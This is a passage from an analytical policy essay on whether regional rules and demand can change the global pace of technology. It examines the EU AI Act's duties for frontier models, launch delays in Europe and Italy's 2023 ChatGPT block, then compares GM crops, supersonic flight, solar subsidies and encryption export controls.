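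Whether the Act's duties start at pre-training or at sale matters for the pace of AI because developers use new models in their own research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it for six months to write code and run experiments for its successor, and begins selling it in July. If the duties start in July, the Act has no effect on those six months of faster research. If they start with pre-training, the AI Office could demand safeguards in January. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with a safety problem. An order like that could slow research as well as sales, but the AI Office has not publicly issued one.

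The dispute over Claude Mythos showed how little power regulators had over a model that was not on general sale. After Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, the Commission spent months pressing for access, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office had its enforcement powers. Officials were asking only to examine the model, a much smaller demand than asking Anthropic to stop developing it.

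### Launching late, launching less, or staying away

A developer that dislikes European rules can launch later in Europe, leave out features there, or not launch there at all. Companies did all three between 2023 and 2025.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator |
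| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | None given |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None given |

Meta launched its assistant in Europe with text chat only, although the American version could also generate images. In September 2024 it released versions of Llama 3.2, part of its family of downloadable models, that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. In April 2025 the licence for Llama 4 had the same exclusion.

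Under the Commission's guidance on the AI Act, a developer that supplies a model to other companies is responsible for meeting the Act's duties for that model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU, according to the trade site PPC Land. If another company then brings the model to Europe in its own product, that company takes on the duties.

The delays in the table lasted two to 18 months. All of them began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the companies that gave reasons mostly cited privacy or competition law. The delays show how developers react to European regulation in general, but they can't be effects of Article 55.

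They also don't appear to have held up research. In May 2023 Google opened Bard to about 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. On the same day it moved the chatbot to PaLM 2, a stronger model. Users in the EU waited two more months for Bard while Google continued to improve it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy provided a small natural experiment in 2023. On 30 March its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April. The rest of the EU kept access, so researchers had an unaffected comparison group, which most studies of the GDPR lacked.

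The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the block, output in Italy fell by about half relative to other European countries, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass internet blocks, such as the Tor network. Output may have fallen partly because programmers spent time trying to regain access.

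A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), suggests the effect was less dramatic. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures both the quantity and quality of their code. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first paper's 50% figure is therefore uncertain. Programmers also rely on AI far more now than they did in early 2023, so a similar ban today would probably disrupt their work more.

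The order was a weak restriction on use, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's most advanced model, stayed available in Italy throughout. But it did change OpenAI's service, partly outside Italy. Within a month, one national regulator had got the company to add an age check for Italians, publish more about how it used personal data in training, and give people across the EU a form for objecting to such use. OpenAI could make these changes without altering its research schedule, and losing a few weeks of Italian revenue was too small a setback to affect what it could build.

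### How far the Act has spread

A figure from the Thomson Reuters Foundation has become the main statistical evidence that the AI Act is setting a global standard. Of the companies that cite the Act when they describe how they govern AI, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. But this is a share of a small group. The Foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of those were based outside the Union:

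**2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies**

That is about 3% of the sample, and roughly 34 of the 96 are American. The Foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to conform.

Many of these companies are probably legally obliged to follow the Act, although Hajdari introduces them as having no such obligation. The American firms that cite it are mostly technology and healthcare companies with a large European business. Following EU law for their European customers is ordinary compliance. A Brussels Effect would mean that they also follow it for customers elsewhere, which the Foundation did not measure. Disclosures are also weak evidence of what companies do. Only 12.4% of the companies in the sample had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

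Alex Engler's analysis for Brookings, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, explains why companies might apply some of the Act's rules worldwide and others only in Europe. LinkedIn uses algorithms to match people to jobs across a single global network, so it can't easily treat Europeans separately. A firm that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes a new model for each job or region, so it can save money by following the Act only in Europe. Engler expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing. The analysis dates from 2022 and concerns a draft of the Act, so it does not cover general-purpose models.

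A frontier model resembles LinkedIn more than it resembles the hiring software, because a developer usually trains one model and serves it to everyone. If the developer tests that model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office, it has also tested the model that Americans and Indians use, and better protection against theft benefits all of them too. Article 55 therefore affects safety work worldwide almost automatically, but it adds to the developer's schedule only if the required testing takes longer than the testing the developer would have done anyway. The companies that signed the code already did a good deal of such testing before the Act required it.

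Foreign governments have shown less interest in copying the Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, although Peru had passed two laws that echoed the European one. But Canada's bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, before Bologa's article appeared. Brazil's had passed the Senate by then, but industry had already weakened some of its provisions. South Korea borrowed the European vocabulary of risk and transparency for its AI law but set the maximum fine at 30 million won, about €21,000. Britain, Japan and Singapore preferred guidance or voluntary rules.

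A California law of September 2025 may be the closest counterpart to Article 55 outside the EU. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But California legislators had been debating frontier safety since early 2024, so it is hard to say how much the EU influenced them.

Scholars also disagree about whether the Act should spread. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) think a Brussels Effect is likely but worry about its consequences. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a faulty lift but is poorly suited to many violations of fundamental rights, particularly those that build up from many small harms. Countries that copy the Act would also copy this weakness.

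The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reviews nine possible malicious uses of AI and finds that the Act extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. Other EU laws cover some of the others, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws. The omnibus has since narrowed one of the gaps by banning systems that produce sexual images without consent.

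Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects more modest and mutual influence. Nobody yet knows which rules for AI work, and the Act itself leaves much open, so Crum thinks regulators will watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU as one participant among several. Crum also points to the Trump administration's resistance to European digital rules. Crum made this forecast when much of the Act had yet to take effect, but CEPA's survey of foreign laws fits the forecast better than it fits the idea of a global standard.

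### Has it slowed American developers?

Nagrath, writing for ITIF, argues that the Act does burden frontier AI development, and that the burden falls on the wrong companies. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, so American developers bear nearly all of it. Fines based on worldwide turnover would leave them with less to invest and make them wary of pioneering work, while their Chinese rivals carried on as before.

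The argument about exposure to fines is sound, but Nagrath overstates the exposure for frontier models. The 7% maximum she cites applies to banned practices, and the limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. For Microsoft, 3% of its $281.7 billion revenue in the 2025 financial year would be about $8.5 billion. Nagrath puts the company's projected annual revenue from AI at $13 billion, so the largest possible fine would take about two-thirds of it. The threat of such a fine gives Microsoft a strong reason to comply or to withdraw a product from Europe. We can infer much less from it about how long compliance takes, and the effect on the global pace depends on that delay.

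Neither Nagrath nor the Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures provide a comparison of release dates, research spending or training compute before and after August 2025. The academic studies of the Act's influence are about laws and company practices. None of these sources shows that the Act has sped up or slowed frontier AI development.

If such an effect exists, some smaller companies might stop training just below 10²⁵ operations to avoid very expensive duties. The leading developers would not show this pattern, because their models are well past that threshold. Researchers could also compare American developers with Chinese ones, which have almost no European business to protect, but this would be difficult because American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to chips over the same period.

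The evidence so far is only circumstantial, and it suggests a small effect. When Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown in September 2026, Article 55 had applied to Anthropic and its American rivals for 13 months. Constantin observed that European law already required much of what the essay proposed, though the essay never mentioned Europe. If the Act had been slowing the leading laboratories much, Amodei would have had less reason to call for a slowdown.

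## When one market's demand decides: GM crops, supersonic flight and solar panels

The AI Act sets conditions for selling in Europe. A region can also change demand directly, by refusing to buy a technology or by subsidizing purchases of it. Companies spend heavily on a new product years before they sell it, and they base that spending on what they expect customers to pay. If a large market closes or opens, companies revise that estimate and may stop or start projects even in countries whose rules haven't changed.

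Suppose a project has a fixed cost *F*, and a company expects worldwide sales to earn it *V* before it subtracts that cost. The project is worth starting if *V* is larger than *F*. If a region that would have supplied a share *s* of those earnings closes its market, the project is still worth starting only if

**(1 − *s*) × *V* > *F***

The effect of closing a market depends on how profitable a project was expected to be, as well as on the size of the market. A product expected to earn four times its cost can lose almost three-quarters of its market and still make a profit, while one expected to barely break even can't lose any. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimated that solar-panel manufacturers paid about $109 million each time they made their panels more efficient. At that cost, a manufacturer that expected to earn $120 million from an improvement would go ahead, but it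 would drop the plan if a tenth of that demand disappeared.

### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted in a laboratory, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. About two years later the EU stopped approving new GM crops, though it never formally adopted a ban. Five member states, the European Commission or both blocked approvals, according to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe a political decision to approve nothing until the EU had stricter rules.

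The United States, Canada and Argentina, which together grew 80% of the world's GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003 about the EU's moratorium on GM approvals. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006) reported the European Commission's reply that the EU had never banned safe GM products and allowed more than 30 on its market. The complainants dated the moratorium from 1998 to 2004. The WTO's panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The panel published its final report in September 2006, after the EU had resumed approvals. The challenge was too slow to give much protection to companies that had to decide during the moratorium what to develop.

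Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM maize and soybeans anyway. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that supported the technology, reported that the world's GM acreage had grown 40-fold in eight years, though from almost nothing. A more informative figure is the further 10% growth in American acreage in 2004, after more than five years of European resistance. Planting might have grown faster without the moratorium, but Europe clearly had not made these crops unprofitable.

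American farmers had other buyers for their GM crops. Livestock in the United States ate most of the country's maize. The moratorium kept new varieties out of Europe, but Europe had already approved the main GM soybean for import in 1996 and went on buying it as animal feed.

Wheat turned out differently. In 1997 the American seed company Monsanto began field trials of a wheat that could survive Roundup, its own weedkiller. On 10 May 2004 Monsanto (2004) announced that it was deferring all further efforts to introduce the wheat, after reviewing its research and consulting the wheat industry at length. Many of the farmers meant to buy the seed had opposed it. Times Higher Education's *The beginning of the end for genetically engineered crop technology?* reported that American and Canadian growers feared GM wheat would destroy their markets in Europe and Japan.

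Their fear makes sense. The United States exports about half its wheat, Canada exports more than half, and people, not livestock, eat most of it. Grain companies also mix the harvests of many farms in the same silos and railway wagons. If a Japanese miller refuses any trace of GM wheat, a farmer who never planted it can lose the sale because a neighbour did. So the growers had reason to oppose the seed even if it would have raised their yields. This gave foreign buyers a great deal of influence over what a company in Missouri could sell in North Dakota, before any of their governments had ruled on the product.

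Monsanto gave another explanation. Carl Casale, an executive vice-president, called shelving the wheat a business decision and said North American farmers were planting nearly 25% less spring wheat than in 1997, according to The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004). Wheat also took up less than 1% of the company's research budget. These facts don't rule out the export explanation, because the shrinking crop had probably left the project so close to break-even that losing even a modest share of buyers would have ended it. Nobody outside the company can say whether the smaller crop or the export risk mattered more.

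Monsanto planned to return to GM wheat when varieties with other new traits were ready, which it expected within four to eight years. It took longer than that for any country to approve a GM wheat for commercial growing. Argentina was the first, in 2020, and its government held back sales until Brazil, the largest customer for Argentine wheat, agreed to import it.

Several African governments were also wary of GM crops. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused GM maize that the United States had sent as aid, and some of its neighbours accepted it only after milling, so that nobody could plant it. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, the United States told the WTO that the EU's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and to obstruct research. The EU answered that WTO members had a right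 to assess the risks carefully before letting such products onto the market.

The disagreement is about what these governments would have done if Europe had been more open to GM crops. Fear of losing European customers is a plausible motive for a country that exports food to Europe, but southern Africans eat most of their maize themselves. South Africa, which sells a lot of fruit and wine to Europe, was already growing GM maize. European arguments about risk may have influenced other governments more than European purchases did, and some governments may have had the same concerns themselves. The United States also made its claim as a party to a lawsuit, and it had crops to sell. Europe plausibly had some influence on African policy, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

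The EU has since moved to relax its rules on gene editing, a newer technique that alters a plant's existing genes, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM rules covered plants made this way. The European Parliament adopted a regulation to change this on 17 June 2026, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a few changes that could have come from ordinary breeding will count as conventional. Those with more extensive changes will stay under the GM rules, as will all plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

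One of the Parliament's aims was to make European farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, companies outside the EU already had low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize on the market or far along in development. Europe's strict rules may have slowed this work but had not stopped it, and European farmers had meanwhile gone without the results. The relaxation is also incomplete, because the EU still has no comparable route to market for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

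### The American ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying at such speeds over land. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Puts US Aviation Technology on Fast Track* (2025) attributes the end of American supersonic development in the 1970s to thousands of complaints about noise and damaged property.

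The ban limited the routes open to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together and that entered service in 1976. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but it could not fly at that speed between New York and Los Angeles, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Airlines around the world had once reserved more than 70 of the aircraft, but only Air France and British Airways operated it regularly, with 14 between them.

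The FAA's ban doesn't fully explain this. Pan Am and TWA, the two American airlines whose orders mattered most, gave up their reservations in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. They may have expected it, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but they also had plenty of other reasons. Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The price of oil then roughly quadrupled within months of October 1973, which put off airlines that were still interested. Concorde was also extremely loud at take-off, and New York's airport authority kept it out until late 1977, so for almost two years it could not fly its best route.

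The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers over Soviet territory, where the American ban on supersonic flight over land didn't apply. The state airline ended the service in 1978 after about seven months. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure doesn't prove that the American ban made little difference, but access to a long route over land was clearly not enough to make a supersonic airliner succeed.

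The ban probably hurt Concorde's already weak business, and it probably did more harm to Concorde's potential successors. For half a century, anyone considering a better supersonic airliner had to leave out domestic flights in the world's largest aviation market. The FAA had also banned a speed rather than a level of noise, so an aircraft with a softer boom would still have had no right to fly at supersonic speed over land. A noise limit would have protected people on the ground about as well and given companies a reason to work on quieter aircraft, so the choice of rule affected the direction of research as well as its pace.

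On 6 June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban within 180 days and to issue final noise standards within two years, according to Business Jet Traveler's *White House Directs FAA To Lift Supersonic Overland Flight Ban*. The order, published as the White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, says regulation has held the technology back for more than 50 years. But it also says recent advances in engineering, materials and noise reduction have made such flights commercially viable, which implies that the law had not been the only obstacle. The ban had not deterred the American company Boom Supersonic, which was already flying a small demonstrator before Trump signed the order, as Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* reported.

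### How German subsidies made solar panels cheaper

Germany is the best example of a region whose demand changed the global pace of a technology, although it sped the technology up. German law had guaranteed a price for renewable electricity since 1990, but it put wind and solar power in the same category, and solar power was then far more expensive. A new law in 2000 set a separate price, or feed-in tariff, for each technology according to its costs, as PV Tech's *Can Germany's energy system cope with even more PV electricity* explains. People who installed solar panels could now work out in advance what they would earn, so manufacturers could expect many installations.

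That expectation attracted investment. The National Research Council's *Meeting Global Challenges* (2012) describes a solar manufacturer that did much of its production in China and whose growth depended largely on the prospect of a future market. Germany provided that market, followed briefly by Spain and Italy. But the company's solar cell had first needed about 15 years of public support for research, so demand alone does not explain its growth.

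The usual way to describe what happened next is a learning curve, on which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is

**cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

Analysts often put *r* at about 20% for solar panels. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many panels, would then cut the cost by 89%. By the same formula, if one country has bought half of all the panels ever made, the industry would be one doubling behind without those purchases, and panels would cost roughly 25% more.

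We can also express this loss as a delay, using the earlier formula for a permanent loss of compute. The world installed 35 times as much new solar capacity in 2015 as in 2006, so annual installations grew by about 48% a year. At that rate, an industry that lost half its output would be about 21 months behind. The true delay would be longer, because more expensive panels would also put off buyers in other countries.

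Half is realistic for Germany at its peak, since it installed about half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009, but its importance then declined quickly. Gerarden estimated that without any government's subsidies to buyers, sales from 2010 to 2015 would have been 51% lower even if manufacturers had cut their costs just as fast. German subsidies accounted for 24% of that difference, or about 12% of world sales. On the learning curve, losing 12% of output raises costs by only 4% and causes a delay of about four months.

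Learning curves show that costs fell as output grew, but they can't separate the savings caused by sales from those that would have come anyway, for instance because silicon became cheaper. Gerarden tried to separate them by modelling the decisions of 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the market for conventional panels. In the model, a company pays to improve its panels when it expects to earn the money back, so it improves them less often if subsidies disappear. Without any subsidies, sales would have been 78% lower, and prices would have fallen only about a third as much as they did.

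The 78% figure assumes that subsidies stimulated every kind of cost saving to the same degree. Gerarden could observe how efficiently panels turned sunlight into electricity, but gains in efficiency explained only 3% to 32% of the fall in manufacturing costs. If subsidies stimulated only efficiency, counting innovation raises their estimated economic benefit by just 4%, compared with more than 100% under the broader assumption. We can therefore be fairly confident that German demand made panels cheaper, but we don't know by how much.

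Most of the benefit went abroad. Gerarden estimated that 86% of the extra solar panel sales resulting from German-induced innovation were outside Germany. *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (Morris, 2016) quotes the energy expert Hal Harvey as saying that the Germans had been "buying a price decline". Germany did not gain lasting leadership of the industry. According to RIFS Potsdam, a German research institute, the tariff led Chinese manufacturers to find cheaper ways to make panels and expand rapidly. By 2010–2015 Chinese companies were making two-thirds of the world's panels.

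Germany could not have reversed all this by closing its market again. When it lowered its feed-in tariff in 2012, German purchases fell, even though panels were still getting cheaper. But the industry kept growing, as Japan introduced a generous tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident and other countries also bought more. Manufacturers had depended on Germany when few other countries wanted solar panels, but by 2012 they could sell to many others.

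### Europe as a customer for AI

The cases differ in how much of the demand the region controlled, whether sellers could supply that region separately, and whether they could find other buyers.

| Technology | Region's share of demand | Separate supply | Other buyers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize and soybeans | Modest | Needed less, since older GM soy stayed legal in Europe | Many, including American livestock farmers | Planting kept growing |
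| GM wheat | Large among export buyers, together with Japan | Very difficult | Few that would accept mixed grain | Monsanto gave up in 2004 |
| Supersonic airliners | Large | Easy, route by route | Few airlines, even over oceans | Concorde had no successor |
| Solar panels | About half in 2009 | Irrelevant to a subsidy | Few at first, many after 2010 | Costs fell worldwide |

For AI, Europe's share of demand is substantial but well short of Germany's in solar power. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), an article on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Europe's share must be smaller, and overall spending on information technology gives a rough idea of its size. Minonne and Siviero (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, put that spending at $4 trillion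 worldwide, including $2 trillion in the United States. Western Europe spends $908 billion, about 45% of the total outside the United States. If Anthropic's foreign sales follow the same pattern, it earns about 15% of its revenue in Western Europe. Leaving out China, where it does not sell its models, raises the estimate to 18%.

A sixth is a reasonable round number. These figures include Britain and exclude the EU's eastern members, so they don't match the EU exactly. They would also be too high if Europeans were slow to adopt AI, but Rama (2026), in *Europe vs the US*, found almost no difference in adoption between European and American consumers and businesses in data from the payments company Stripe.

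The faster an industry grows, the sooner it makes up for the loss of any single market. If Europe stopped buying AI, and every frontier developer permanently lost a sixth of its revenue and cut its compute by the same proportion, growth in compute would be set back by about seven weeks, given that compute is growing fourfold a year. In the solar industry, which grew by 48% a year, losing a sixth of output would have meant a delay of five and a half months.

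Even seven weeks is probably too high in the short run. If compute becomes as scarce as Juijn expects, developers could quickly sell the freed capacity to other customers. If they used it for research instead, the closure might briefly speed up their work. The reaction of investors, who fund much of developers' spending, would be a bigger worry. If they took Europe's exit as a sign that other countries would follow, they might provide less money, and compute might grow more slowly for years.

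By the formula at the start of this section, a loss of one-sixth could also stop a project whose expected earnings exceed its cost by less than 20%. The largest training runs might fall into this group if costs rise faster than revenue. But an AI developer can make a training run smaller or start it a few months later, whereas Monsanto could only sell its wheat or shelve it.

AI developers can also keep their markets apart much more easily than wheat farmers can, as OpenAI did when it blocked only Italy. Exclusion from one market is more likely to reduce sales elsewhere when the customers are businesses. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, and many companies build AI models into software that they sell worldwide. If Europe excluded one model but allowed its rivals, an American software company might choose a rival it could use everywhere, much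 as American farmers turned against a seed that might lose them their exports. The excluded developer would then lose more than its European sales, but its competitors would gain most of that business. The threat of exclusion would therefore do more to make developers follow European rules than to reduce total investment in frontier AI.

European governments are trying to increase demand for AI with their data-centre plans, as Germany did for solar power with its tariff. But American spending is so much larger that the plans will probably have little effect on the pace of frontier development. European money would have more effect in a market with few other customers, such as solar power in 2000. Tools for testing and securing AI models might be such a market. If so, guaranteed European purchases could speed up work on safety without making the models advance much faster.

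## Export controls before AI: encryption, satellites and execution drugs

Europe buys too little AI to set the pace of development by closing its market. A region can also refuse to sell something that developers need, but this holds them back only until they find it or an adequate substitute elsewhere. The United States restricted exports of encryption software and satellites, and the EU restricted exports of drugs that American prisons used in executions. Buyers found ways around all three restrictions, some in a few minutes and others after more than a decade.

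### Lists, licences and end-use checks

Governments usually control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, by listing them. The list describes products by technical features, such as the precision of a machine tool, so that companies can work out whether their products are on it. A company whose product is listed normally applies for a licence and tells officials what it wants to sell, who will use it and for what purpose. The buyer may have to sign a promise not to resell the product or put it to military use, and officials sometimes visit later to check that it is where it should be. Under exceptions, companies can ship many goods to friendly countries without a separate licence. EU members share one list, but each government decides on its own companies' licences.

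American export law is stricter about weapons than about dual-use goods. As Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the State Department licenses munitions sale by sale, and the exporter has to name the actual customer. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, mostly by category and destination, and considers "foreign availability", meaning whether foreign suppliers would make the sale if Americans could not. The munitions rules include no such test, so the State Department can block a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same product from another country. Both encryption and satellites spent years under the munitions rules, and much of the fight over them was about which department should be in charge.

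### From CoCom's veto to Wassenaar's discretion

A control works better if every country that makes the product applies it. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee formed in 1949 to keep military technology from communist countries. It had 17 members when it closed in March 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), CoCom worked by consensus, so any member could veto another's export of a listed product. The United States was the most likely to use its veto, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with sales.

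CoCom had no founding treaty and relied on its members to enforce its rules. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, although Japan and Norway were both members.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself what to license, a principle called national discretion. They tell one another when they refuse a licence. Another member may still approve the sale, known as undercutting, but must notify the others within 60 days if the goods are sensitive. The United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, and Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

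Without a veto, the most lenient supplier sets the policy instead of the strictest. Suppose three members make a certain machine tool and each, judging independently, would refuse half of all applications. If each can veto any sale, a buyer succeeds one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). If each decides only for its own companies, a buyer that asks all three gets at least one licence seven times in eight (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%).

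Something similar happened with machine tools for China. In the mid to late 1990s, the United States refused nearly half of the applications to export them, while European governments approved almost all of theirs, according to the trade magazine American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*. The magazine represents American manufacturers' side, but the complaint is plausible because the rules allowed governments to make different decisions.

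Members still have to agree on changes to the lists, which has become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Wassenaar and similar groups nevertheless made small updates in 2025.

### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper who has no better method must try every possible key. For a key of *n* bits,

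**possible keys = 2ⁿ**

Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to break as a 40-bit one.

The United States treated nearly all encryption as a munition until the 1990s. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a deal with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security that gave products with keys of up to 40 bits faster export approval. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a personal computer would have needed less than a day by 2000. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

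Even such weak encryption could have troubled the NSA if everyone had used it. Diffie and Landau point out that an agency listening to millions of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to keep each one, so it cannot spend hours breaking the encryption first. The NSA was therefore better off if most people did not encrypt at all.

The limit also reduced encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted its use there. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. Making a separate version for Americans cost extra, and that version had to work with the foreign one. Offering both also showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere or left encryption out. This is an example of what Bradford calls non-divisibility, though the rule applied to exports rather than imports.

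The industry's main argument against the limit was that encryption products were available from foreign suppliers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise and found 546 foreign products.

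The 1999 count of encryption products shows that someone looking for strong encryption could get it, but not how many people used it. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, also paid for part of the research. In 1996, a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged companies from improving security.

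The German company Brokat is better evidence of lost business. Founded in 1994, it offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the export limit had helped a foreign competitor sell much more than encryption.

The controls also could not keep code from crossing borders. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. While a grand jury was investigating him, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop publication. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules on encryption source code violated freedom of speech,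 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The United States relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. In 1996 it gave the Commerce Department control of commercial encryption exports and allowed the export of 56-bit products if the manufacturer promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In December 1998, after American pressure, the 32 other Wassenaar members agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits, which their rules had previously exempted. The agreement also freed all products with keys of 56 bits or less. But in January 2000 the United States gave up most of its own controls. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to almost any customer outside government after a technical review, and they could sell common retail products to governments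 too.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* argued that the controls still worked, because most countries able to make advanced encryption were friendly and a small group of companies supplied much of the world. But of the 1,094 licence applications in the 2000 financial year, officials refused nine, worth about $3 million in total, and approved 842, worth $1.9 billion. By then the system was mainly a way for the government to find out what companies were selling.

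The limit did little to stop people who sought out strong encryption, but for most of a decade it restricted people who used whatever came with their computer. Their encryption depended more on the default settings of a few American browsers and operating systems than on the number of foreign products available.

The export rules still harmed security after they ended. In the 1990s, servers had to support "export-grade" encryption so that foreign browsers could connect, and many kept supporting it. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could ask the server for its export-grade key, and many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. Breaking the key cost about $100, according to the security news site Threatpost. The NSA's website was vulnerable, and Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of servers with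 certificates that browsers trusted were at risk.

Logjam, a related flaw, came to light two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, showed that after a week of preparatory calculations an attacker could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack worked against 7% of the million most popular websites. The paper traced the weakness to the American export rules and warned of the "long-term debilitating effects of deliberately weakening cryptography". There is little public evidence that criminals exploited either flaw on a large scale, and administrators fixed most of the servers quickly. But a rule meant to let the NSA read foreigners' messages was still making Americans less secure 15 years after its repeal.

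### The rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added export controls aimed at software that breaks into computers. European companies, including Italy's Hacking Team and the British-German maker of FinFisher, had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new entry defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades a device's defences in order to take data or run outside commands. It controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

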